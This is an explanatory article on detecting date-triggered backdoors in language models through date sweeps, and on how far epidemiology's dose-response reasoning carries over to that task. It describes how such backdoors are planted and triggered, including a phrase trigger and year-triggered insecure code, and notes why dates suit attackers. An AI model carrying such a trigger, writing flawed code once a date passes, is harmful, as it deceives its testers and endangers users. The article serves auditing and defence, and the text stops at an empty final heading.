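# What the shape of a language model's response to different dates can show about backdoors

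## What is a date sweep, and why would anyone look at its shape?

In a date sweep, a tester gives a language model the same task many times and changes only the date. The result is a response curve, which plots the rate of some behaviour against the date. The curve can reveal whether the model behaves differently at different times, which matters partly because somebody may have trained it to misbehave from a certain date onwards.

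Suppose a tester asks a model for a short function that takes a name from a web form and looks it up in a database. A carelessly written function lets a visitor run database commands by typing them into the form. The tester opens the prompt with "Today is 3 May 2020", sends it 200 times and counts the functions with this flaw, then repeats the test for 3 May of each year through 2029. Say that about 14 percent of the functions are flawed for each year from 2020 to 2026, and about 60 percent for each year from 2027 to 2029.

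The 14 percent is unsurprising. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports tests of eight ordinary models on three sets of coding tasks, with no date cue. The average share of vulnerable answers ranged from 8.5 to 37.0 percent, depending on the task set and on which flaws counted. The rise in the invented sweep needs explaining, particularly why all of it falls between two neighbouring years.

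### How a date reaches a model

Training sets a language model's weights, the many numbers it consists of, and a prompt dated 2029 does not change them. The same weights therefore produce all ten points of the curve, so the points can differ only because the text differs or because of chance in how the model picks its words. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, removed the chance by always taking the most probable next piece of text. Rerunning their baseline date then reproduced every answer exactly, so they could attribute any difference between two dates to the date.

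A model can receive text that the user does not see, such as a system prompt, which a developer or provider puts ahead of the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude web and mobile apps send one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply up-to-date information. Willison (2026) quotes part of one such prompt, which says that access to two Anthropic models was suspended in June 2026 and that Claude knows of this "only from this notice", because the events came after its training data ended.

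That boundary is the training cutoff, the date after which a model has little or no training data. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026. Older models have earlier cutoffs. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2023 for Claude Opus 3. A sweep from 2020 to 2029 therefore crosses the cutoff in different years for different models, and crossing it can change a model's behaviour even without a backdoor.

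Open models often get the date from their chat template, the code that arranges messages into the model's input. Zahran and colleagues examined six models whose templates write a date into the system prompt. Five of the templates take the date from the computer's clock. The sixth, for Meta's Llama 3.1, writes 26 July 2024 unless someone supplies another date. All six also print a training cutoff just before the date.

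Hosted services can add a date to a model's input without showing it to the tester. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could name the current date even though it didn't appear in the part of the prompt they controlled. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes instructing several models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February. A sweep on such a service may therefore vary one date while a second date in the same input stays fixed.

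The user's message and attachments can also indicate the date, through an email header, a price, a remark about an election result, or a file's timestamp.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trains the model to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes first.

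A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour, and its clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts it answers correctly. In a working backdoor of Khilar's kind, the attack success rate is near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, as it was before the poisoning. A drop in clean accuracy would alert the model's owner to the attack.

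We can read both numbers off the coding sweep if we assume for now that the trigger is any stated year from 2027 on. The attack success rate is 60 percent, the share of flawed functions for the sweep's last three years, and clean accuracy is 86 percent, the share of sound functions for the first seven. The 60 percent overstates the backdoor's effect, because the model writes flawed code 14 percent of the time even without the trigger.

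Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a conditional rule and counts cues about time among the possible triggers. A function T equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and the system follows a malicious policy in the one case and a benign policy in the other. Applied to a sweep, with r(d) for the rate of flawed code at date d, this gives:

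r(d) = b when T(d) = 0, and r(d) = a when T(d) = 1.

Here b is the model's ordinary rate of flaws and a is its rate under the trigger, so the curve takes only those two values. If T switches on in 2027 and stays on, the curve jumps once, from b to a. In practice, training only approximates this rule, and prompts that nearly match a planted trigger may also partly activate it.

A date is a convenient trigger because ordinary software adds it to many conversations without the attacker's help, and because testing before release happens on earlier dates than use afterwards. Matsuoka recounts that researchers have built models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave one year and flawed code when it gave the next. This is why a sudden change in a model's responses between consecutive years attracts suspicion.

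### Stated, implied and asked-about dates

The coding sweep varies the stated date, which the prompt explicitly gives as the present. The tester could instead delete the opening line and provide a project folder whose files have timestamps from 2027 and whose notes mention that year's events. The present would then be an implied date, which the model has to infer from clues. The tester could also keep the present fixed and ask which security rules applied in 2021, in 2022 and so on. That would vary the asked-about date, which is the date of the event a question concerns.

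A result for one of these sweeps need not hold for another. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the prompt "In [year] there" and recorded whether the predicted next word was in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). As the year rises, the prediction moves from past to future, and the crossing point lies near the training cutoff. They then added a system prompt stating the current year and tried 351 different years. A small model that they had trained with such prompts named the stated year correctly 94.6 percent of the time, but the crossing point of its tenses matched that year only 1.7 percent of the time. In newer models from two other families, the best figure for the tenses was 53.3 percent. A stated-date sweep can therefore be flat for one behaviour even when the model reports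 the stated date correctly.

When a date is only implied, the model may also infer it wrongly. *RUMBA* (2026), a benchmark of how well systems recall a user's earlier conversations, found accuracy about 30 points lower on questions that referred to time implicitly than on those that did so explicitly, even when the model had the whole dialogue. Recalling a conversation is a different task from working out today's date, but similar errors would blur an implied-date curve, because some answers plotted at 2027 would be based on a guess of 2025 or 2028.

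A model may also read a date and treat it as false. Google's Gemini 3 had pre-training data only through 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that, in replies to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model did not accept that the year was 2025 until it had access to live information. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) dates the exchange to the day before the model's release on 18 November 2025. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case with an implied date, in which the model's summarised reasoning classed a nonfiction newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. A sweep's horizontal axis shows the date the tester supplied, which is not always the date the model uses to answer.

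Dates in attached documents can also interfere with a sweep. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave five open models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a day by which the newer version was the right one to use. Each version was labeled with a collection date, which records when someone fetched the copy and has no bearing on its content. In one arrangement, the newer version's collection date was the day in question and the older version's was the day after. Swapping these two dates lowered the share of correct answers by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points, though the page text stayed the same. If a tester varies the stated date but leaves old timestamps in the attached files, those timestamps can also affect the answers.

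### The shapes a response curve can take

Some early tests compared only two dates. In one that Willison recorded in December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received the same coding task under two system prompts, one that set the month as May and one that set it as December. With 477 answers for each month, the December answers were about 5 percent shorter on average. Comparing two dates can show a difference, but a tester needs the dates in between to see whether the change happens all at once or builds up month by month.

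A flat curve stays at one level, apart from chance variation. Zahran and colleagues found a nearly flat curve in Llama-3.1-8B when they held the day at 14 July and tried about fifty different years between 1 and 9999. The model's score changed by no more than 5.2 points on either a mathematics test or a general knowledge test. But the same model scored 36.5 points lower on the knowledge test when the date was 17 January 3846, so a flat curve across years does not rule out large changes on other dates.

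A gradient builds up over several dates. In the coding example, the share of flawed functions might be 14 percent in 2023, 25 in 2024, 37 in 2025, 48 in 2026 and 60 in 2027. A step makes the same rise between two neighbouring dates and is flat on either side. Both curves are monotonic, meaning they never reverse direction.

A single-year spike or dip is a rate far above or below those of the years on either side. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model in the same study, lost 16.7 points on the knowledge test at 1941, with no reliable change at 1940 and a smaller loss of 9.4 points at 1950. On a test of following instructions, it lost between 5 and 21 points at years from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000, a wide trough rather than a single-year dip.

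In a V-shaped curve, the rate falls over several dates to a low point and then rises again; in an inverted V, it rises to a peak and then falls. Either shape would fit a behaviour that depends on how far the date is from some reference point. Oh and colleagues found roughly this kind of dependence on distance, although they compared pairs of dates and did not run a sweep. Swapping collection dates did the most damage when the dates were close to the day in question and much less when both were far from it.

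Irregular jumps go up and down with no overall trend. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this pattern on multiple-choice questions when they tested nine models with dates from 1 January to 31 December 2024. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, and a date that raised one model's score above its yearly average was no more likely than chance to do the same for another model. On a test that runs the model's code to see whether it works, scores on the best and worst dates differed by as much as 7.3 points.

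Inferring a cause from the shape of these curves requires assuming that reasoning about dates produces gradual curves in language models and that triggers produce sharp ones. Both assumptions can be tested. The first is plausible because a model that reasons about the date has little reason to treat 2027 very differently from 2026. One more year has passed since its training data ended, and a few more software libraries have probably gone out of date, so its behaviour should change only slightly. The second is plausible because a trigger is either present or absent, so the behaviour should switch with it. If both assumptions hold, the coding curve that stays at 14 percent up to 2026 and at 60 percent from 2027 is evidence of a backdoor, and a slow climb between the same two levels would be evidence against one.

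## What does a dose-response curve prove in epidemiology, and does the reasoning carry over?

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, also draw conclusions from the shape of a curve. They ask whether more of a suspected cause goes with more of the disease. The way an effect changes with the amount of exposure is called a dose-response relationship. The best-known argument for treating it as evidence of causation comes from a lecture by the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill.

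### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill gave his lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, in January 1965 to the Royal Society of Medicine's new section on occupational medicine. Doctors in that field often found that a disease was more common among workers in some trade than among other people, and had to decide whether the work was the cause. Hill proposed nine viewpoints from which to examine such an association before calling it causal.

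| Viewpoint | Question | Hill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils |
| Consistency | Do different investigators find it in different circumstances? | 36 separate inquiries found a link between smoking and lung cancer |
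| Specificity | Does the excess appear only in certain workers and certain diseases? | Nickel refiners in South Wales had far too many cancers of the lung and nose, but not of other organs |
| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or the early disease may change the diet |
| Biological gradient | Does the disease become more common as exposure rises? | Lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked |
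| Plausibility | Does biology offer a mechanism? | Eighteenth-century biology offered none for the chimney sweeps' cancer |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit the other known facts about the disease? | Smoking and lung cancer rose over the same generation |
| Experiment | Does the disease decline when someone reduces the exposure? | An employer cuts the dust in a workshop |
| Analogy | Has a similar cause had a similar effect? | After thalidomide and rubella, slighter evidence would do against another drug or virus in pregnancy |

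Later writers call these the Bradford Hill criteria, but Hill did not believe in hard-and-fast rules of evidence. He thought that none of the nine could settle whether a link was causal and that none was indispensable. He meant them to help people judge whether another explanation would fit the facts equally well or better.

### Biological gradient

Hill's example of a gradient was lung cancer deaths among doctors. Each year the disease killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers, 0.57 per 1,000 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. The rise is close to a straight line. If we place the two middle groups at 7.5 and 19.5 cigarettes, each extra daily cigarette goes with about 0.07 more deaths per 1,000, both from 0 to 7.5 and from 7.5 to 19.5. Hill thought this steady rise added "a very great deal" to the fact that smokers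 die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

It does so because it makes rival explanations harder to construct. Suppose that cigarettes are harmless and that some hidden trait, such as an inherited weakness, causes the extra deaths and also inclines people to smoke. Let r₀ be the death rate without the trait, r₁ the higher rate with it, and p the share of a group that has it. The group's death rate is then

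r₀ + p(r₁ − r₀).

The ratio between two groups' death rates can never exceed the ratio between their values of p, the share of each group with the trait. Hill put the death rates of the three smoking groups at 8, 20 and 32 times the rate of the non-smokers. The trait would therefore have to be at least 8, 20 and 32 times as common among light, middle and heavy smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every heavy smoker had it, no more than about 3 percent of non-smokers could. Hill argued that a feature of life so closely tied to smoking, and to the amount smoked, ought to be easy to detect, so the objection is weak if critics cannot name one.

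He thought the case would have been weaker, but not necessarily lost, if light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, since a more complicated causal relationship might still hold. He also warned that investigators often lack a satisfactory measure of the exposure. This is a greater problem when the exposure is a date, because a date is not obviously an amount of anything.

The dose-response gradient has since gained a formal role in GRADE, the most widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Evidence from studies without random assignment starts at "low" certainty, and a gradient can raise it by one level, as *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) describes.

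### Causes with a threshold

Some causes have no effect until the exposure passes a certain level. Columbia University's *Problems with using criteria for casual inference*, a teaching page adapted from a textbook by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, gives this as the main problem with the gradient criterion. Shimonovich and colleagues cite allergens as an example of such a cause.

Asbestos is an example of how a threshold can arise. Fedak, Bernal and colleagues (2015), in *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century*, explain that small amounts of asbestos cause measurable genetic damage to cells in the laboratory, but the damaged cells then die off. Disease begins only when there is more damage than this cell death can remove. If all the workers in a study had exposures below that point, the investigator would find no gradient, even though asbestos is known to cause disease.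 If half were below it and half well above, the investigator would find a jump in disease.

A cause can even produce a curve much like the step in the coding sweep. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts of endocrine disrupting chemicals* compares two chemicals that interfere with thyroid hormone. Perchlorate competes with iodine for entry to the thyroid gland, so its curve should be S-shaped. Bisphenol A (BPA), used in plastics, acts indirectly on the hormone's receptor, and its curve should look more like a "square wave", with abrupt changes between levels.

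A gradual curve for a group can also be made up of sharp individual thresholds. Suppose that the first of ten people falls ill at a dose of 1 unit, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. Each person goes from well to ill at a single dose, but the share of the group that is ill rises by 10 percentage points with each unit. The same could happen in a date sweep if the model switched from sound to flawed code at a different year for each coding task. The average across tasks would then look smooth even though the change in each task was sharp.

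### Curves that change direction

The doctors in Hill's study died at higher rates the more they smoked, but some dose-response curves rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Toxicologists call these curves non-monotonic. A drug may stimulate a receptor at low doses and block it at high ones. Both too little and too much of a vitamin harm people, through two separate processes that each change in only one direction as the dose rises.

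Chemicals that disrupt hormones have caused the longest argument over such curves. Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, point to hundreds of studies that report them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) commissioned a review to find out how many would survive scrutiny, and More, Benford and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses on EFSA's human health risk assessments*, recount its method. The reviewers took data sets with at least five dose groups and put six questions to each:

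- Could random variation around a flat line explain the pattern?
- Could random variation around a monotonic curve explain it?
- Could one outlying dose group explain it?
- Is the effect in one of the two directions smaller than 5 percent?
- Is the curve too steep, or otherwise the wrong shape, to be biologically realistic?
- Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

Each check was a question, and a data set passed if the answer was no. Of 179 data sets from live animals, 10 passed all six checks and 36 passed five. In most of the others, a single outlying dose group probably created the apparent change of direction.

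A second team reanalysed the data by simulating 10,000 curves compatible with each experiment and counting how many had each shape. The method has since produced unstable results in some cases. For one set of heart-rate measurements, the probability of a U-shape was 66.1 percent under one simulation method and 99.98 percent under another. More and colleagues concluded that toxicology has no gold standard for deciding whether a curve is non-monotonic. In their own case studies, they found no clear sign of a non-monotonic curve for BPA, but they found a biologically plausible one for the effect of DEHP, a plastic softener, on testosterone levels after birth.

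The Endocrine Society (2021) called the draft an "inaccurate assessment" of these curves. EFSA's later *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health related to the presence of bisphenol A (BPA) in foodstuffs* suggests that a lack of studies designed to detect low-dose effects may have contributed to the disagreement.

A dose-response curve can bend because people at different doses differ in other ways, as research on alcohol shows. For years, light drinkers appeared healthier than both abstainers and heavy drinkers, producing a J-shaped or U-shaped curve. Harvard Gazette's *Alcohol may not benefit the heart, researchers say* (2022) reports a study of 371,463 British adults that found this pattern for heart disease. But the light and moderate drinkers also exercised more, ate more vegetables and smoked less than the abstainers. When the researchers adjusted for just a few such habits, the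 apparent benefit shrank considerably.

Research on dementia found a similar U-shaped curve, with the lowest risk among people who had fewer than seven drinks a week. Boston University's *Any Alcohol Consumption is Associated With Increased Dementia Risk* (2026) describes a further analysis using Mendelian randomisation, which compares people by inherited variants that incline them to drink more or less. Chance largely determines who inherits which variant, so the comparison comes closer to an experiment. In this analysis the U-shape disappeared, and the risk rose steadily with genetically predicted drinking. Hill's question about which came first applies here, because people in early mental decline tend to cut down on alcohol, which had probably made light drinking look protective.

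A 2026 study by George, Naimi, Keyes and colleagues, cited in Drug Policy Facts' *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Associated With Increased Risk Of Mortality And Morbidity*, also found no protective effect at low levels of drinking. The alcohol curves show the risk of inferring a mechanism from a curve's shape when people choose their own exposure.

### Gradients without causation

A gradient can also appear when the exposure has no effect on the disease. Shimonovich and colleagues illustrate this with alcohol and tuberculosis. Overcrowded housing may lead people to drink more, and it also helps tuberculosis spread. Overcrowding is then a confounder, a common cause of the exposure and the disease.

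A confounder can easily produce a gradient. In an invented example, tuberculosis strikes 5 in 1,000 people in crowded homes and 1 in 1,000 elsewhere, however much they drink. If 10 percent of abstainers, 30 percent of moderate drinkers and 50 percent of heavy drinkers live in crowded homes, the rates in the three groups are 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0 per 1,000. The rates rise in a straight line even though alcohol has no effect. An investigator who compared only people in crowded homes would find a rate of 5 per 1,000 at every level of drinking.

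Hill's smoking data are hard to explain by confounding, mainly because the ratios are so large. Here the heaviest drinkers have only about twice the abstainers' rate, and a confounder five times as common among the heaviest drinkers is enough to explain the difference.

*The impact of increasing dose on overall survival in prostate cancer* examines the same problem in a real treatment. Patients who received higher doses of radiotherapy lived longer. But doctors might have given lower doses to men with high levels of PSA, a protein in the blood that indicates more advanced disease. Earlier work had found that, compared with men whose PSA was below 10, the death rate was 1.32 times as high in men with a PSA between 20 and 40, and 1.91 times as high in men with a PSA above 40. The investigators used these figures to calculate how unevenly men with high PSA would have to be spread across the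 dose groups to mimic a benefit from radiotherapy.

Confounders often rise along with the exposure, so Shimonovich and colleagues conclude that a gradient may add less to a causal argument than people commonly assume.

### How much a gradient adds

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a way to test this doubt with data. The analyst pairs people with similar measured characteristics and supposes that a hidden difference makes one person's odds of exposure up to Γ times the other's. A Γ of 1 means no hidden bias. The analyst then raises Γ until the data no longer provide evidence of an effect. If this takes a large Γ, the finding is robust, because only a large hidden bias could explain it away. Rosenbaum concluded that a dose-response pattern sometimes increases this robustness and sometimes does not.

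*Towards Robust Matched Observational Studies with General Treatment Types* (2024) works out when each happens by comparing statistical tests that use the size of the dose with tests that ignore it. Using the dose made findings more robust if the curve was straight or grew steeper at higher doses, and less robust if it levelled off. But when the analysis allowed for little or no hidden bias, one of the dose-based tests was the most efficient for all six curves compared, including those that levelled off. So even in epidemiology, the value of knowing the doses depends on the shape of the curve and on how much hidden bias the analyst allows for.

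Fedak and colleagues take a compatible view from molecular biology, calling a monotonic curve "an overly simplistic representation of most causal relationships". They say that most curves are not straight and that the shape can vary between studies with the population, the route of exposure and the outcome measured. They accept thresholds and U-shapes as ordinary findings. But they warn that this tolerance can let investigators with enough kinds of data interpret a criterion to fit their results. Auditors of language models run the same risk if they decide what a suspicious curve looks like only after seeing the model's curve.

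### The experimenter assigns the date

Hill needed the gradient because nobody had assigned the doctors' exposure. They chose how much to smoke, and that choice might have been linked to something else that caused cancer.

Shimonovich and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. The effect of an exposure on a person is the difference between what happened to them and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both, so investigators compare groups. The comparison is fair only if the groups would have fared alike under the same exposure. Random assignment makes this likely. If a coin toss decided who drank, overcrowding would be about equally common among drinkers and abstainers.

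A date sweep goes further than a randomised trial because the tester can observe both potential outcomes. The tester can give the same weights the same task with a 2026 date and again with a 2027 date, in separate conversations so that neither answer affects the other. The comparison is exact if the tester removes chance from the model's choice of words, as Zahran and colleagues did. Otherwise the tester compares rates. In the invented coding sweep, with 200 answers for each date, the 46-percentage-point jump between 2026 and 2027 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 38 to 54, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

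Confounding can return if the tester is careless. For example, a provider might update its service after the tester has run all the 2026 prompts but before the 2027 prompts, which would make the update look like an effect of the date. Running the prompts in random order prevents this, and removing stray timestamps from attached files prevents a similar error.

With these precautions, a difference in the model's behaviour between two dates establishes that the date matters, whether the change is gradual or a step. Testers look at the shape of the response to find out why the date matters, and in particular whether someone planted the behaviour.

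Perchlorate and BPA should have different dose-response curves because they act through different mechanisms. This example from toxicology is only a partial precedent for auditing a language model, because it involves predicting the curve's shape from a known mechanism. An auditor has to infer the mechanism from the shape, which works only if few other mechanisms produce the same shape.

### The reversed inference

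Epidemiologists use Hill's criterion to count a gradient as evidence for causation. The criterion does not justify counting the absence of a gradient as evidence for a backdoor, which is what auditors do when they treat a step as a warning sign.

In terms of probability, Hill's claim is that a gradient is more likely if the exposure causes the disease than if it does not:

P(gradient | causal) > P(gradient | not causal).

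It follows that the absence of a gradient is more likely if the exposure is not the cause. At most, then, a missing gradient is a reason to suspect chance or confounding. A well-run sweep has already excluded both. The auditor's question involves a different pair of probabilities:

P(step | backdoor) and P(step | some other response to the date).

The date has a causal effect in both cases, so we can't use Hill's inequality to determine which of these is larger. That requires evidence about language models. Suppose 90 percent of models with a date-triggered backdoor and 45 percent of ordinary models would show a step on some task. A step would then double the odds of a backdoor, whatever they were beforehand. If only 1 percent of ordinary models showed one, a step would multiply the odds by 90.

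Medical investigators also read abrupt curves differently. Toxicologists usually take a sudden rise as a sign of a threshold, and under one of EFSA's six checks, an unrealistically steep curve is a reason to doubt the data.

Hill described a sharp break at a calendar date. A nickel refinery in South Wales made certain changes in 1923, before anyone had recognised a special hazard there. Among men who first entered the works after that year, he reported no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer. Nobody had identified the chemical responsible, but Hill considered the evidence enough to prove a grave industrial hazard. The break suggested that something had changed at the works around 1923, but investigators needed knowledge of the refinery to suggest what it was. An auditor who finds a step at 2027 should likewise look for whatever distinguishes 2027 from 2026 for that model and that task,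 which could be a planted trigger.

### What does carry over

Several of Hill's other viewpoints, including specificity, suit a date sweep better than the gradient does. Among about 1,000 nickel workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when Hill would have expected one, and 11 died of nasal cancer, when he would have expected a fraction of one. The 11 deaths from other cancers were almost exactly as many as expected, and the 67 deaths from all other causes were slightly fewer than the 72 expected. This pattern suggested that something in the work caused cancer in the lungs and nose, and it made a general explanation such as poverty or poor health less likely.

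A tester can check for specificity by seeing whether a date changes only one kind of behavior. If the rate of database flaws jumps at 2027 while the model's arithmetic, general knowledge and other coding habits stay the same, the cause is probably something narrow. If everything gets worse at once, the date may simply be disrupting the model in general. Neither result is conclusive, because an innocent rule about one kind of task could also produce a narrow change, and a backdoor could have broad effects. Hill pointed out that a single cause can have many effects, as when contaminated milk spreads scarlet fever, diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases. Fedak and colleagues note that epidemiologists now widely regard specificity as weak evidence, partly because people encounter so many exposures together, which is less of a problem for a tester who controls the whole prompt.

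Negative controls develop the same idea. Shimonovich and colleagues propose head lice as a negative control in the tuberculosis example. Drinking does not cause head lice, but overcrowding may spread them. If drinkers still have more lice after investigators adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the tuberculosis result is suspect too. In a date sweep, a tester can include behaviours that the date should not affect, or replace the date with text that should have no effect.

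Plausibility needs more caution. An auditor may reasonably ask whether anything known about a model's training or prompt would explain a change at 2027, but Hill did not think investigators could demand a plausible mechanism, because plausibility depends on what people know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century prize essayist who thought it absurd for a ship's passenger to blame his typhus on vermin, although lice are now known to carry the disease. Researchers also do not fully understand why language models behave as they do, so an auditor who cannot think of an innocent reason for a step has not shown that none exists.

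Of Hill's viewpoints, experiment transfers best to language models. Hill thought the strongest support for a causal claim might come from changing the suspected cause and watching the result, as when people give up smoking. In medicine, such a test can fail even when the suspicion is correct. Fedak and colleagues observe that removing an exposure may not reverse a disease already under way, or may do little if the disease has several causes. A language model with no memory between conversations starts each one from the same state, so a tester can remove, restore and move a cue as often as necessary. The tester can change each suspected cause of a step separately and see whether the step disappears or moves.

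## What is the dose when the exposure is a date?

A calendar year is a position in a sequence. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day smokes twice as much as someone who smokes 10, but 2028 does not contain more of anything than 2027 does. Before testers can ask whether a behaviour increases with the dose, they have to choose a scale, which is a rule that turns each date into an amount. At least four scales are plausible, and the same results can have a different shape on each.

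### Four possible scales

The dose can be the number of years past the training cutoff. If the cutoff is c and the date in the prompt is d, the dose is d − c for dates after the cutoff and zero for earlier ones. This scale suits a behaviour that depends on how much recent information the model lacks, such as warning users that a software library may have changed.

The dose could also be |d − p|, the distance in either direction between the date and p, the year the model treats as the present. If p is 2025, then 2015 and 2035 are equal doses. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, found a similar dependence on distance. They took copies of T5, an early language model, trained each one further on text from a single year, and tested it on text from other years. Performance fell roughly linearly with the gap between the two years,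 whether the test text was older or newer. The exposure in this experiment was the training text, so a date in a prompt may not act the same way.

A tester can also keep the date the same and vary the strength of the evidence for it. For example, the tester might only state in one prompt that it is May 2027, and add emails, news articles and file timestamps from that month in another. Something similar happened in Andrej Karpathy's conversation with Gemini 3. Storyboard18 reports that news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches did not convince the model that it was 2025, but live information did. In that one conversation, the response changed abruptly with the evidence for a fixed date.

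The last scale is the model's confidence that a particular event has happened. Suppose the model from the coding sweep avoids database flaws by using a certain library, and stops using it once the library seems to be discontinued. Let q be the model's confidence that this has happened, from 0 to 1, and let the share of flawed functions be

14 + 46q percent.

If the training data includes an announcement that support for the library will end on 31 December 2026, q might be 0.02 for May 2026 and 0.98 for May 2027. The share of flawed functions would then rise from about 15 to about 59 percent from one year to the next. If there is no announcement and q rises by 0.1 a year, the same formula gives a rise of 4.6 percentage points a year. The model responds to its own confidence in the same gradual way in both cases. But in the first case no date in the sweep gives a q near 0.5, so the curve cannot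 show what the model would do if it were unsure.

### One curve on several scales

In another invented sweep, a model sometimes asks the user to confirm the date before it answers. It does so more often when the date is far from 2025:

| Stated year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that query the date (%) | 30 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |

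These figures form a V when plotted against the calendar year. The V becomes a straight line when they are plotted against distance from 2025, rising from 6 percent at zero years to 30 percent at four. Years past the cutoff would be a poor scale here, because a cutoff at the end of 2025 would give the first five columns all a dose of zero, even though their rates range from 6 to 30 percent.

The tester can also use these figures to check the reference year. On a distance scale, two years at the same distance should have the same rate. If the tester had wrongly assumed that the model's present was 2023, 2021 and 2025 would both be two years away, but their rates are 30 and 6 percent.

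A scale that keeps the dates in order, such as the logarithm of the years since 1900, can stretch or squeeze the gaps between them, but it cannot turn a V-shaped curve into a steady rise. Only a scale that changes the order, or gives two different dates the same dose, can do that. But a tester who is free to reorder the dates could sort them by the rates they produced and call the resulting order a dose, which would make every curve monotonic. The scale and its reference year should therefore come from a separate measurement or from a decision made before the sweep.

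The natural scale for months may be a circle. Nylund and colleagues also trained 58 copies of T5, each on one month of news from 2012 to 2016. Each copy did best on its own month but also did relatively well on the same month in other years. As the gap between the training and test months grew, performance fell but partly recovered every 12 months. A dip at one isolated year, such as the one at 1941 in Llama-3.2-3B, fits neither a circle nor a distance scale.

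### Which year does a model treat as the present?

The distance scale requires a value for p, which the tense experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues provides. The year at which a model switches from "was" to "is" or "will" shows where it places the present. In the prompt "In [year] there", the year is an asked-about date, and the model has to supply the present because the prompt doesn't state it.

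For each year from 1950 to 2050, the researchers added up the probabilities the model gave to "was" and "were" as the next word, and did the same for "is", "are" and "will". In every model, these five words together received more than 90 percent of the probability on average. The first year in which the total for "is", "are" and "will" exceeds the total for "was" and "were" is called the model's associative current year, because it is inferred from an association between words.

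The researchers measured the associative year in 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. On average, it was 0.85 years, or about 10 months, from the training cutoff. An older method, which looks for the month whose version of Wikipedia text a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. Eight models changed tense before their cutoff year, four during it, and one a year after it. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but one model then changed tense in January 2029, five years after its cutoff.

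The associative year changes with the text that a model trains on. OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, was trained in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. After the first stage, the tense changed at 2021 in the version with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and at 2022 in the version with seven billion. After the second stage, it changed at 2023 and 2024 respectively. The researchers also counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the two collections. The year implied by these counts also moved later, from 2020 to 2024 by one counting method and from 2017 to 2023 by another.

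The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it by averaging the answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Before instruction training, the small OLMo 2 gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the instruction data, the resulting model gave 2223. When they instead removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently gave 2021. Instruction training therefore makes a model's answer consistent, and the years in the data largely determine what that answer is.

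Direct changes to the weights show that a model's associative and declarative years are separate, although in a finished model both usually lie close to the cutoff and so look like a single belief about the date. The researchers edited the small OLMo 2 to move the year at which its tense changes, aiming for eight years between 1988 and 2223. The change of tense landed within six years of the target each time, but the model still said that it was 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the declarative year hit all eight targets exactly, and the change of tense stayed between 2020 and 2023.

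Factual knowledge gives another estimate of the present. The researchers asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave an answer that was correct at the cutoff for 4 percent of prompts, and one that had been correct earlier for 81 percent. A behaviour that depends on such facts may therefore have an earlier reference year than one that depends on grammar.

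### When the dose does not arrive

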